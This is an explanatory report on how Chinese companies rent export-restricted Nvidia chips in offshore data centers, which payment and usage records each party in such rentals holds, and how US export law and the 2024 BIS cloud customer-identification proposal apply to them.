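# Payment trails of rented GPUs: offshore cloud, decentralized compute marketplaces and financial monitoring

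## Renting restricted chips abroad and the records that payment leaves

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). US companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the fastest of these chips, and since October 2022 the United States has required anyone supplying those to China to have a license. Some Chinese companies still use them by renting chips located in other countries. For instance, engineers in China send work over the internet to a data center in Malaysia that has the chips. Export lawyers call this remote access. It is a form of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the industry term for renting servers, storage or chips over the internet.

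Buying a chip abroad leaves customs declarations, shipping papers and a physical object that an inspector can count, but renting one leaves none of these in the renter's name because only data and money cross the border. The payment is therefore one of the few traces of a rental that outsiders such as banks hold. Its usefulness depends partly on the law, which determines whether a given rental is suspicious at all, and partly on what each company involved happens to record.

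### Which chips, and for whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, classifies advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original 2022 controls, justified them on the grounds that China wants such chips to build AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

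Since November 17, 2023, a seller of restricted chips has needed a license whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). This is true even if the buyer itself is in Singapore or Frankfurt. BIS restated the requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026), after receiving questions about whether it still applied.

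BIS long reviewed license applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which made the license requirement close to a ban. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review, provided that they score below 21,000 on the government's measure of computing power and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the license conditions, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The conditions also cover the buyer's "know your customer" (KYC) procedures, which check who a customer is and who owns the customer, before and during the business relationship. These checks are meant to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

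The score, called total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip announced in 2022, reaches about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps the choice of number format from changing the result much. At 8 bits the H100 runs about twice as fast, but the bit length is half as long, so its TPP is still about 15,800. BIS does not count the doubled speeds Nvidia also advertises for matrices in which many entries are zero. The October 2023 rule set the main control threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

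Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, license applicants must add up the TPP of every integrated circuit, so a server with eight H100s has a total TPP of about 127,000.

TPP measures how fast chips are, while a rental bill also depends on how long the customer uses them. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $18,000 pays for ten of them for thirty days, with an aggregate TPP of about 158,000, or for 7,200 of them for one hour, with an aggregate TPP of about 114 million. Nobody can therefore calculate the quantity that export law measures from a payment without also knowing the hardware and the hours.

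### Why a rental was not an export

BIS (2009) set out its position on rented computing long before the AI boom, in a letter answering a company's questions about "grid and cloud computing". It reasoned that an export requires something to be sent, and that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The service therefore falls outside the Export Administration Regulations. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software or non-public manuals, that transfer would be an export.

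BIS wrote that the provider therefore had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. The inquiring company had also told BIS that a provider cannot see which application a customer runs. For payment monitoring, this part of the letter matters as much as the main holding, because a cloud company could take money without knowing whose it was or what the machines were doing, except where sanctions or a few weapons rules applied. Companies that kept good customer records in those years often did so for billing or credit.

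BIS went further and set aside an existing access restriction. Some computers had gone abroad under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. The bureau decided that the bar did not apply where a cloud service spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which machine a given user had accessed. That premise holds less often now, because GPU customers commonly pay by machine type and by the hour, and a provider that bills this way has to log which account held which machines.

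The second letter that lawyers usually cite, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers less than its reputation suggests. It concerns online stores whose customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS followed its 2009 reasoning that no software leaves the country when a foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back, although technology still might. DeButts (2014) counted the letter as the third BIS opinion on cloud services. BIS did not consider warehouses of AI chips in either letter, and in the earlier one it warned that different facts might bring different obligations.

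When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it put no restrictions on IaaS providers and instead asked for public comments on the idea, as Covington's *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) noted. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore could not buy an H100 without a US license but could rent one nearby. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls previously did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chip itself would have needed a license. That changed in November 2026, when BIS began requiring a license for large-scale remote access under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

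For most of the period in which Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad, the rental payments that banks saw were usually evidence of lawful purchases.

Even under the 2009 letter, a US person needed a license to provide computing services that the person knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons, or missile work in certain countries. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that the services would do so. Treasury sanctions applied separately. In May 2025, BIS (2025) updated its earlier opinions with a policy statement. Training an AI model for a company headquartered in China could now require a license if the parties knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covered exporters who sell chips to data centers, data centers that already have the chips, and US persons who provide support. BIS added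 that companies may not avoid the requirement by deliberately remaining ignorant.

The same statement defined an in-country "transfer" as a change in end use or end user. Under that definition, a chip can be legally transferred without leaving its rack, which is hard to reconcile with the older idea that a rental triggers no export controls because nothing ships. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) described the November rule as making "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely. An ordinary commercial rental still seems to have been lawful, since two letters support that reading and BIS left the question open after considering it in a rulemaking, but a company that rented out chips in 2024 cannot treat the question as settled.

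### Who holds which record

In a hypothetical case, a company in Shenzhen wants to rent 64 H100s for thirty days. The company is the end user because its engineers will use the chips, but its subsidiary in Singapore signs the contract, as a broker might in other cases. The subsidiary orders from a reseller, which rents out capacity it buys from a cloud provider. The provider runs the servers and leases space and power from the owner of a data center in Malaysia. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, the provider bills the reseller $115,200.

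This chain is not suspicious in itself, since companies use local subsidiaries for tax and billing, and resellers are a normal part of the cloud business. Many rentals have fewer links, and sometimes one firm owns the building and the chips and deals directly with the customer. But each extra link splits the records further.

| Link | Records it normally holds | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
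| End user | Agreement with its subsidiary or broker, internal budget, the computing work itself | Who owns the chips |
| Subsidiary or broker | Contracts on both sides, invoices, bank or wallet statements | What the work is for, if it is an outside broker |
| Reseller | Customer accounts, invoices sent, the provider's bill | Who stands behind a broker |
| Cloud provider | Contract with the reseller, invoices, usage logs | Who the reseller's customers are |
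| Data center owner | Lease, power use, equipment on site | Who uses the servers, and for what |

Usage logs are the most detailed of these records. They typically show the account, the type and number of machines, the start and stop times, and often the IP addresses used to connect. Only these logs let an investigator work out that $115,200 paid for 64 H100s for 720 hours, or an aggregate TPP of about one million. Their weakness is that they name the account holder, which in the invented case is the reseller.

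The firms that move the money hold different records. A bank message contains the names and accounts of payer and payee, the amount, and a short text field that may contain an invoice number or "cloud services". US rules require transfers of $3,000 or more to include identifying information. A card record shows the merchant, a code for its line of business, the amount and the date, and the bank that issued the card knows who the cardholder is. If the customer pays in cryptocurrency, the sending address, receiving address, amount and time are recorded on the blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone can read that entry, but it contains no names and, like the bank and card records, doesn't normally mention the chip rented, such as an H100.

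The two sets of records are hard to match by amount. The reseller adds a margin, so the subsidiary might pay $130,000 for capacity that cost the reseller $115,200. The reseller may also pay the provider once a month for forty customers together. An investigator who has the bank messages for both payments still needs the reseller's ledger to work out how much of the monthly sum was for Shenzhen.

Banks and cloud companies also have different legal duties. US law requires banks to carry out KYC checks and to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction looks unlawful. SARs go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs US anti-money-laundering rules, and are confidential, so the bank may not tell the customer about them. A company that only rents out servers is not a financial institution under these rules and has no duty to file SARs, although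 it holds usage logs that the bank doesn't see. While renting restricted chips abroad was lawful, a bank would often have had nothing to report even if it knew exactly what a payment was for.

### Seeing, understanding and stopping

Discussions of "tracking" payments for compute tend to conflate three questions, which have different answers for the same payment. These are whether anyone can see the payment, whether anyone can tell what it buys and for whom, and whether anyone can lawfully stop it.

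Anyone can see a cryptocurrency transfer on a public blockchain, but they cannot tell from the entry alone whether the money paid for GPU time, a debt or an NFT. Fewer people can see a bank transfer, but those who can will find the payer's name. The cloud provider knows exactly what it sold but may not know that a company in Shenzhen is using it.

Stopping a payment requires both the practical ability to block it and a legal basis for doing so. A bank can hold a transfer, a card company can decline a charge, and a cloud provider can suspend an account under its terms of service. Private firms may do some of this because they dislike the risk, but a government that wants to compel them must identify a rule that the transaction breaks.

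In the invented case, the subsidiary's bank could see the payment to the reseller. Anyone trying to work out what the subsidiary bought, and for whom, would have needed the provider's usage log, the reseller's ledger and the subsidiary's ownership records, which were held by different companies, quite possibly in different countries. If the rental took place in 2024 and involved no sanctioned party or known weapons use, US export law, as most lawyers then read it, gave no one grounds to block it.

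## How Chinese firms rent offshore compute and pay for it

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, rents about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Southeast Asian data centers from Oracle, a US cloud provider. The five-year lease is worth about $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, relayed these terms from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter. They also described the payment, which is rare. Tencent is paying about 30% upfront, or roughly $2.1 billion.

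For most other rentals, reporters can usually establish who uses the chips and roughly how many there are, sometimes what the contract is worth, and seldom how the money moved. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*, some Chinese engineers have gone through brokers and paid in cryptocurrency. The large known rentals, however, are ordinary commercial contracts in four forms that often overlap: a direct lease, a lease through a foreign subsidiary, a purchase through a reseller or other intermediary, and a data center built for one tenant.

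### Direct leases

In a direct lease, the Chinese company and the owner of a foreign data center agree on a number of chips and a term. The owner reserves or installs the machines, the company's engineers log in from China, and the company pays the owner. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes this as the typical arrangement. Two people with direct knowledge told the newspaper that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and that offshore training had grown steadily since the US government restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's China-only chip, in April 2025. The article does not give chip counts, prices or the names of the data center owners for either company.

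Both companies also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China, so a payment from ByteDance to a Malaysian data center is not necessarily for training. Some training also has to be done in China. Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they cannot customize a model abroad on a Chinese client's records.

Much more is public about a smaller renter, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. It uses 2,304 Nvidia chips in Jakarta from the Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a US company that builds servers. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company. After INF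 Tech signed the rental contract, Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 chips each from Aivres for about $100 million. The servers were in place by October 2025.

Indosat paid the $100 million for the hardware, about $43,000 a chip. Tom's Hardware does not report the rental price or how INF Tech pays it. A bank that handled the $100 million would have seen an Indonesian telecom company buying servers from a US supplier, in a transaction that did not involve the Chinese user.

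The bank that handles the rent knows more, because the payment for a direct lease names the real parties, such as INF Tech and Indosat or Tencent and Oracle, though it probably doesn't mention the chips. Nvidia sold to Aivres and can learn who will use the chips only by asking down the chain. In this case Aivres knew, because it had introduced INF Tech and Indosat. Nvidia told the Journal that its compliance team clears partners before they receive shipments. BIS knew the least, because Indosat needed no US license to rent to INF Tech and so had no need to tell the bureau about the contract.

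The Chinese server maker Inspur renamed its US subsidiary Aivres after the United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023, according to the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026). That source, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, also mentions federal investigations. Tom's Hardware reports only that some people claim Inspur owns part of Aivres.

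Juro Osawa and Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were also offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, and that many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia were open to the same customers. These offers do not show how many chips Chinese customers rented, if any, or what they paid. If a US company did rent chips to them, it would hold the contract, invoices and usage logs all in one place, so US investigators could reconstruct the deal more easily than a rental in Jakarta.

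Even a blacklisted company could rent chips. In 2019 the United States put iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company, on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations to which suppliers may not send US technology without a license. In March 2023 two iFlytek employees told the Financial Times that the company was renting Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Staff quoted in ForkLog's *Media* described renting as expensive but workable, saying, "iFlytek cannot buy chips, but that's not a problem."

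The employees described training on other companies' clusters, which may have been inside China. The same Financial Times report discusses AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company, among the private firms that provide access to high-end US chips. The iFlytek case is therefore good evidence that a listing did not stop a company from renting, but it reveals little about payments going abroad. Caixin Global (2025) dates iFlytek's full commitment to Chinese chips to October 2022, which suggests that the A100s were a stopgap. In 2025 the company was planning to lease domestic computing power.

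### Leases through a foreign subsidiary

ByteDance gained access to Nvidia chips in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. Spring signed a cloud services contract with Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips. Nscale used a $105 million loan, with Macquarie Bank as agent, to finance 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips, a Blackwell model, at its data center in Glomfjord. Spring's payments made up 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). That revenue was $33 million, so Spring paid about $24 million.

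Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, checked the Financial Times' account of this deal against Nscale's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nscale did not name its largest customer in the prospectus for its share sale. Spring's name appears in the loan agreement, which Nscale had attached to an earlier draft of its registration. Neither document mentions ByteDance, and the link between Spring and ByteDance comes from the newspaper's reporting.

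A subsidiary conceals little more than the parent's name. Nvidia sees demand from Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale's bank sees payments from Spring, a Singapore company with an uninformative name. Spring's bank should know from its KYC checks that ByteDance owns it, but may not know that the invoices are for B200s. A regulator who read the filings closely could have identified the chips, the town, the lender and the contracting company, but not the parent. That is a serious gap for export rules that depend on where the parent is headquartered.

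The lenders knew more than a bank that only processes payments. Lenders that finance chips want to know who will pay to use them, and here a single loan agreement listed both the customer contract and the exact number of GPUs. In April 2025, seventeen months before the Financial Times identified Spring's parent, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) described another financing document, in which Nscale sought about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance.

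Nscale's Chinese business has since grown considerably. Its agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies are worth about $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). ByteDance's leases cover capacity in Iceland and Norway, and Tencent plans to use about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. The deals are at different stages, so the total doesn't show how much the Chinese companies have paid.

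### Resellers and other intermediaries

Chinese universities and state laboratories announce many purchases in public tenders, which Reuters used in 2024 to find much smaller rentals. Reuters reviewed 50 tender documents from the previous year, in which 11 Chinese entities had sought US technology or cloud services, according to Data Center Dynamics. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($28,027) on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account to use servers with A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, Taipei Times (2024) reported.

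The university's bank would see a payment between two Chinese organizations, quite possibly in yuan. If Yunda held the AWS account in its own name, Amazon and its bank would see Yunda as the customer. Nvidia would see nothing useful, since it sells chips to Amazon in bulk and Amazon's customers share them. No BIS rule required anyone to report the sale. XM's *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* reproduces a statement in which Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws. The university's own procurement notice revealed the purchase.

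Tenders can also mislead because they record planned purchases, which may not happen. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with its own language model, announced that it intended to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services because Alibaba could not supply enough computing power. VOA reported that a spokesperson later said the lab had not gone through with the purchase. The tenders therefore do not establish that all 11 entities became customers.

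Intermediaries are also part of much larger deals. Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company known until recently for data analytics and marketing services, announced in its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) that it had "indirectly" signed up one of the world's largest cloud providers. The contract, made through a business partner, NowNaw Japan, was worth $135.342 million a year for the use of a planned data center in Osaka with 5,000 B200 chips. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) reports that another large order in October 2025 also went through NowNaw.

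NowNaw, a Tokyo company, accounted for 30.5 billion yen of Datasection's 33.6 billion yen in revenue in the year to March 2026, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026), which spells the name NauNau. The article adds that Datasection records revenue before it receives the cash, which suggests that it bills at least partly in arrears. Tencent, by contrast, is paying Oracle a large sum in advance.

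Datasection, citing confidentiality, has never named the customer behind NowNaw, and its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) still leaves it unnamed. Press reports identify the customer as Tencent. Wccftech quotes the Financial Times, whose sources said Tencent was behind more than $1.2 billion in contracts for a significant portion of 15,000 Blackwell processors. Barron's had a source who learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The identification is fairly solid because two newsrooms reached it, but both relied on unnamed sources, and Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied it.

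This structure is more opaque to a bank than ByteDance's. An ownership search can link a Singapore subsidiary to its parent, but a search on NowNaw, a business partner of Datasection, would not necessarily reveal NowNaw's customers. Datasection's bank may see only one Tokyo company paying another. The bank that receives NowNaw's incoming payments is the most likely to see Tencent or a Tencent affiliate, provided that no other company is in between.

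### Data centers built for one tenant

Datasection's Osaka project is also an example of a data center planned around a single customer. The customer asks for capacity, the operator orders chips to match, the two sign a multi-year contract, and the rent pays off the hardware. On July 4, 2025, Datasection (2025) announced that it had procured 625 servers and was developing the cluster at the request of a potential client. It announced the order six days later.

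MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news, puts the price of the Osaka chips at $272 million and the value of the three-year contract at $406 million. A repost is a poor source, but the contract figure matches the $135.342 million a year in Datasection's own notice. The contract is thus worth about one and a half times the price of the chips, which explains how a small company can take on such a purchase and why w.media calls the reliance on one customer the biggest structural risk in Datasection's business.

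ByteDance's largest reported project of this type is in Malaysia. It was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy 36,000 B200 chips worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article also mentions "500" GPUs, which makes sense only as a count of 72-GPU racks, like the ones Indosat bought. Aolani was to buy the hardware from Aivres, which also supplied the INF Tech deal. An Aolani spokesperson said the company was then running about $100 million worth of hardware, so at most a small part of the plan was in operation in March 2026. As with INF Tech, the reported sum is the value of the hardware, and the rent is unknown.

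In these projects, the operator pays a server maker for chips, and the tenant pays the operator rent. Records of the hardware payment don't include the tenant's name, and records of the rent payment may not mention the chips, so a bank that handles only one of these payments sees only part of the arrangement. BIS, if it looks at the export at all, sees chips going to a company in Japan or Malaysia. Nvidia has a better chance than either of noticing something unusual, because it has reason to ask who will use the chips when a marketing-data company suddenly orders thousands of its best ones.

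In late 2026 Nvidia and its sellers began to restrict cloud rentals to Chinese firms. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's cloud partners. After the new US license rule for remote access, some sellers went further and refused to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Neither policy works if the seller checks only the name on the contract, because a cloud company could truthfully list Spring as a customer in Singapore or NowNaw as one in Tokyo.

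### The size of the rentals and how they became public

| User | Other parties | Chips and place | Money reported | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle | About 100,000, Southeast Asia | About $7 billion over five years | Newspaper sources |
| Tencent, according to the press | NowNaw Japan, Datasection | Much of 15,000, Japan and Australia | Over $1.2 billion | Company notices, then newspaper sources |
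| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | 36,000 planned, Malaysia | About $2.5 billion in hardware | Newspaper sources |
| ByteDance | Spring, Nscale | 2,304, Norway | About $24 million in 2025 | Financing papers and newspaper reporting |
| INF Tech | Indosat | 2,304, Indonesia | About $100 million in hardware | Newspaper investigation |
| Shenzhen University | Yunda, AWS | Number unknown | $28,027 | Tender document |

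The Oracle lease is worth about 250,000 times as much as the university's account. Few rentals are known apart from the tenders, and those whose length is public run for three to five years. This pattern is partly due to large rentals being easier to discover. A contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars involves lenders, suppliers and often shareholders, any of whom may talk about it or have to disclose it. A private company that spends $28,000 on cloud servers publishes no tender, so small rentals could be common without anyone outside the cloud business knowing.

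Even for the largest contracts, the payment amount is a poor indicator of what hardware is being rented. If the Osaka chips run around the clock, the customer pays about $3.09 per chip-hour. The same calculation for the Oracle lease gives about $1.60. Differences in chips and services may explain some of the gap, but a bank wouldn't know what each contract covers. At Oracle's rate, the annual Osaka payment of $135 million would rent about 9,700 chips, nearly twice the actual number.

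No payment alert revealed any of these rentals, as far as published reports show. Reporters found them through employees, business contacts, financing papers, stock exchange notices and tenders. The closest thing to a public payment trail is in Tencent's accounts. Its cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus 13.8 billion yuan ($2.06 billion), which its chief financial officer attributed to AI infrastructure spending and prepayments for compute. Tencent disclosed this company-wide total itself, and it can't be matched to the Oracle lease.

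No alert is publicly known, but banks may still have noticed something, because SARs are confidential. Banks also had little reason to file any while such rentals were lawful. The US government's information from other sources was incomplete too. In August 2026, more than three years after iFlytek's employees described their rented A100s, officials were still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

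That November, three people familiar with the matter said Chinese firms were hurrying to secure more Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington could tighten the rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, had asked about data centers in Europe, mainly for running its models but also for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

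## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are and record how each one pays. BIS appears never to have finalized the rule, but the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), still matters here because it lists each item of payment data a cloud company should hold.

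The proposal grew out of concern about foreign hackers rather than chips. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, building on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). Foreign attackers were renting US servers, using them for theft or espionage, and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not keep track of who their customers were. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21.

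President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, also called for US providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to require their foreign resellers to verify customers. BIS combined the two orders' requirements in one proposal.

Because of this history, the proposal has no special provision for China or for restricted GPUs. A provider would have had to identify a customer from Shenzhen the same way as one from Toronto, and could then have kept serving both.

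### Which companies would have had to ask

BIS defined an IaaS product as a service that supplies processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined". This definition covers GPU rental, whether the customer rents a whole machine or part of one. It also includes free trials and sets no minimum purchase, so providers would have had to collect the same basic data for a $40 account as for a $40 million one.

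A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product, including a US reseller. "US person" covers companies organized under US law, their foreign branches, US citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States. It does not cover foreign subsidiaries, which BIS agreed to leave out after commenters argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond the executive order.

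The test therefore depends on where a company is organized or located, not on who owns it. A Chinese-owned cloud company incorporated in Delaware would have had to comply, while a Singapore company wholly owned by a large US cloud company would not, at least as a provider. For Tencent's lease from Oracle, the answer could have depended on which Oracle company signed the contract, and the press reports do not name that company.

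The definition, read literally, also covers an American who rents out a spare GPU through a decentralized compute marketplace, a network that pools chips from many independent owners. The Blockchain Association (2024) told BIS that the rule did not apply to blockchain systems or their participants, and that if BIS disagreed, it would have to address the question openly and take comments.

### The payment data

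Each provider would have had to write and follow a "customer identification program". The provider had to determine whether a prospective customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they all were, it needed no further checks. Otherwise, it had to collect a minimum set of data before opening the account and then verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The program also had to specify when the provider would refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account if verification failed.

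The proposal required providers to collect at least each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details, and the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access. A company also had to give its principal place of business, the country under whose law it was organized, the names of its beneficial owners, and the places from which it would use the service.

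For payment, the provider had to obtain the "means and source of payment for the Account". Seven items follow in the rule.

| The rule's wording | What it would probably mean in practice |
|---|---|
| "Credit card number" | The card that the provider charges |
| "Account number" | The bank account that pays the bill |
| "Customer identifier" | A number that a payment company assigns to the customer |
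| "Transaction identifier" | The reference for a single payment, such as the code of a blockchain transfer |
| "Virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier" | The address that sends cryptocurrency |
| "Equivalent payment processing information, for alternative sources of payment" | The matching details from, say, a payment app |
| "Any other payment sources or types used" | Anything else, such as prepaid credit |

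The items in the list are joined by "or", so a provider would presumably have recorded only those that fit the way a customer paid. BIS defined neither "means" nor "source". The source of a payment could be the card itself or the person whose money is behind it. The seven items favor the first, narrower reading, because they all identify payment instruments, customers' payment profiles or transactions. The list does not include the cardholder's name, the bank's name, or the person who funded a wallet. If a Hong Kong firm's card paid a Singapore company's bill, the provider would have had the card number on file, but an investigator might have had to ask the card's issuer to learn that the firm was in Hong Kong.

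The wallet address is potentially more valuable because a blockchain entry doesn't name the payer, and a cloud company's file would have linked the address to a customer whose identity the company had checked. That helps only when the customer pays from its own wallet. If it pays through a cryptocurrency exchange, the sending address may belong to the exchange.

The identification file did not have to include the amount paid, the type of chip or the hours of use. Those details stayed in the provider's invoices and usage logs, for which the proposal set no retention period.

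Timing is another weak point, because the provider had to obtain the data before opening the account, when a transaction identifier may not yet exist. Customers later had to report new beneficial owners, but the text contains no similar duty to report a new card or wallet. A change in payment method might therefore have gone unrecorded until the provider's next required periodic check that the customer's information was still accurate.

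Providers already collected much of the payment information the proposal would have required. Commenters told the department in 2021 that US providers did not all collect the same data before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a payment method. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, wrote that sign-up systems collect at most what a provider needs for payment and invoicing. Some providers may not hold card numbers, since card processors often give merchants a substitute code. Still, collecting payment details would have been a smaller change than the accompanying duties to verify identity, identify owners, keep records, and make foreign resellers do the same.

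### Owners, records and resellers

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. It called for providers to collect the same identifying data about foreign beneficial owners as about customers. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, providers rarely if ever asked about owners at the time.

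The definition covers individuals, whereas the chip controls depend on where the parent company is headquartered. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring could have given Singapore as its country of organization and listed the individuals who control it. Their addresses might have shown a link to Beijing, but there was no field for the parent's name or headquarters.

The proposal would have required providers to keep customers' identifying data, a copy or description of the documents they relied on, the results of their checks, and an explanation of how they resolved any discrepancies. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Providers would have held the records themselves and sent BIS annual certifications describing their programs, listing foreign resellers and counting the foreign customers whose identity remained unverified. The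 certifications would not have included customers' card numbers or wallet addresses. Law enforcement could have requested the records in an investigation.

The proposal required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers had their own identification programs. If the department asked for a reseller's written program, the provider had to supply it within ten days. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it had to end the relationship within thirty days.

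The example of the invented Shenzhen company, which rents through its Singapore subsidiary and a reseller, shows how the proposal would have worked. Suppose the reseller is also in Singapore and the cloud provider is a Delaware corporation.

Before opening the account, the reseller has to collect the subsidiary's name, Singapore address, owners and bank account number, which make the customer look Singaporean. The reseller also has to record where the subsidiary will use the servers and which IP addresses connect to them. If the subsidiary answers honestly and the engineers connect directly, these records point to Shenzhen. In this version, the reseller has a good chance of learning who the end user is.

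The Delaware company has the reseller's payment details and a copy of its identification program, but may not have a file on the subsidiary. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that the owner of the infrastructure may have no reason to hold a reseller's customer or payment data, which resellers guard as a commercial asset. The Commerce Department sees the reseller's name on a list. An official who wants the subsidiary's file has to know to ask for it and then get it from the reseller in Singapore, whose strongest incentive to cooperate is keeping its US supplier.

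The record would be even weaker if the Shenzhen company rented through an outside broker instead of the subsidiary. The proposal defines the customer as whoever contracts with the provider, so the owners on file would be the broker's. A broker that openly resold the capacity would count as a reseller and would have to identify the Shenzhen company. If the broker claimed to be buying for itself, the reseller that supplied it might have no record of the Shenzhen company beyond some IP addresses.

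None of these duties apply if an Indonesian company owns the servers and rents them out directly, as in INF Tech's case in Jakarta, even though the chips are the same. ByteDance's supplier in Norway was British, and the owner of the Osaka cluster was Japanese. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told BIS that it has no jurisdiction over providers from outside the United States. Of the reported rentals, the proposal would have applied most clearly to one of the smallest, Shenzhen University's account with Amazon Web Services. If Yunda, the intermediary, was reselling Amazon's capacity, it would have had to identify the university.

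### Training reports and special measures

Under one part of the proposal, providers would have sent customers' payment data directly to the government. A provider would have had to file a report if a transaction could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have been due within fifteen days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. It would have included the customer's identity, the same seven payment items, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the chip model, and the customer's security practices. A foreign reseller would have reported to its US provider, which would have had to pass the report on within thirty days of the transaction.

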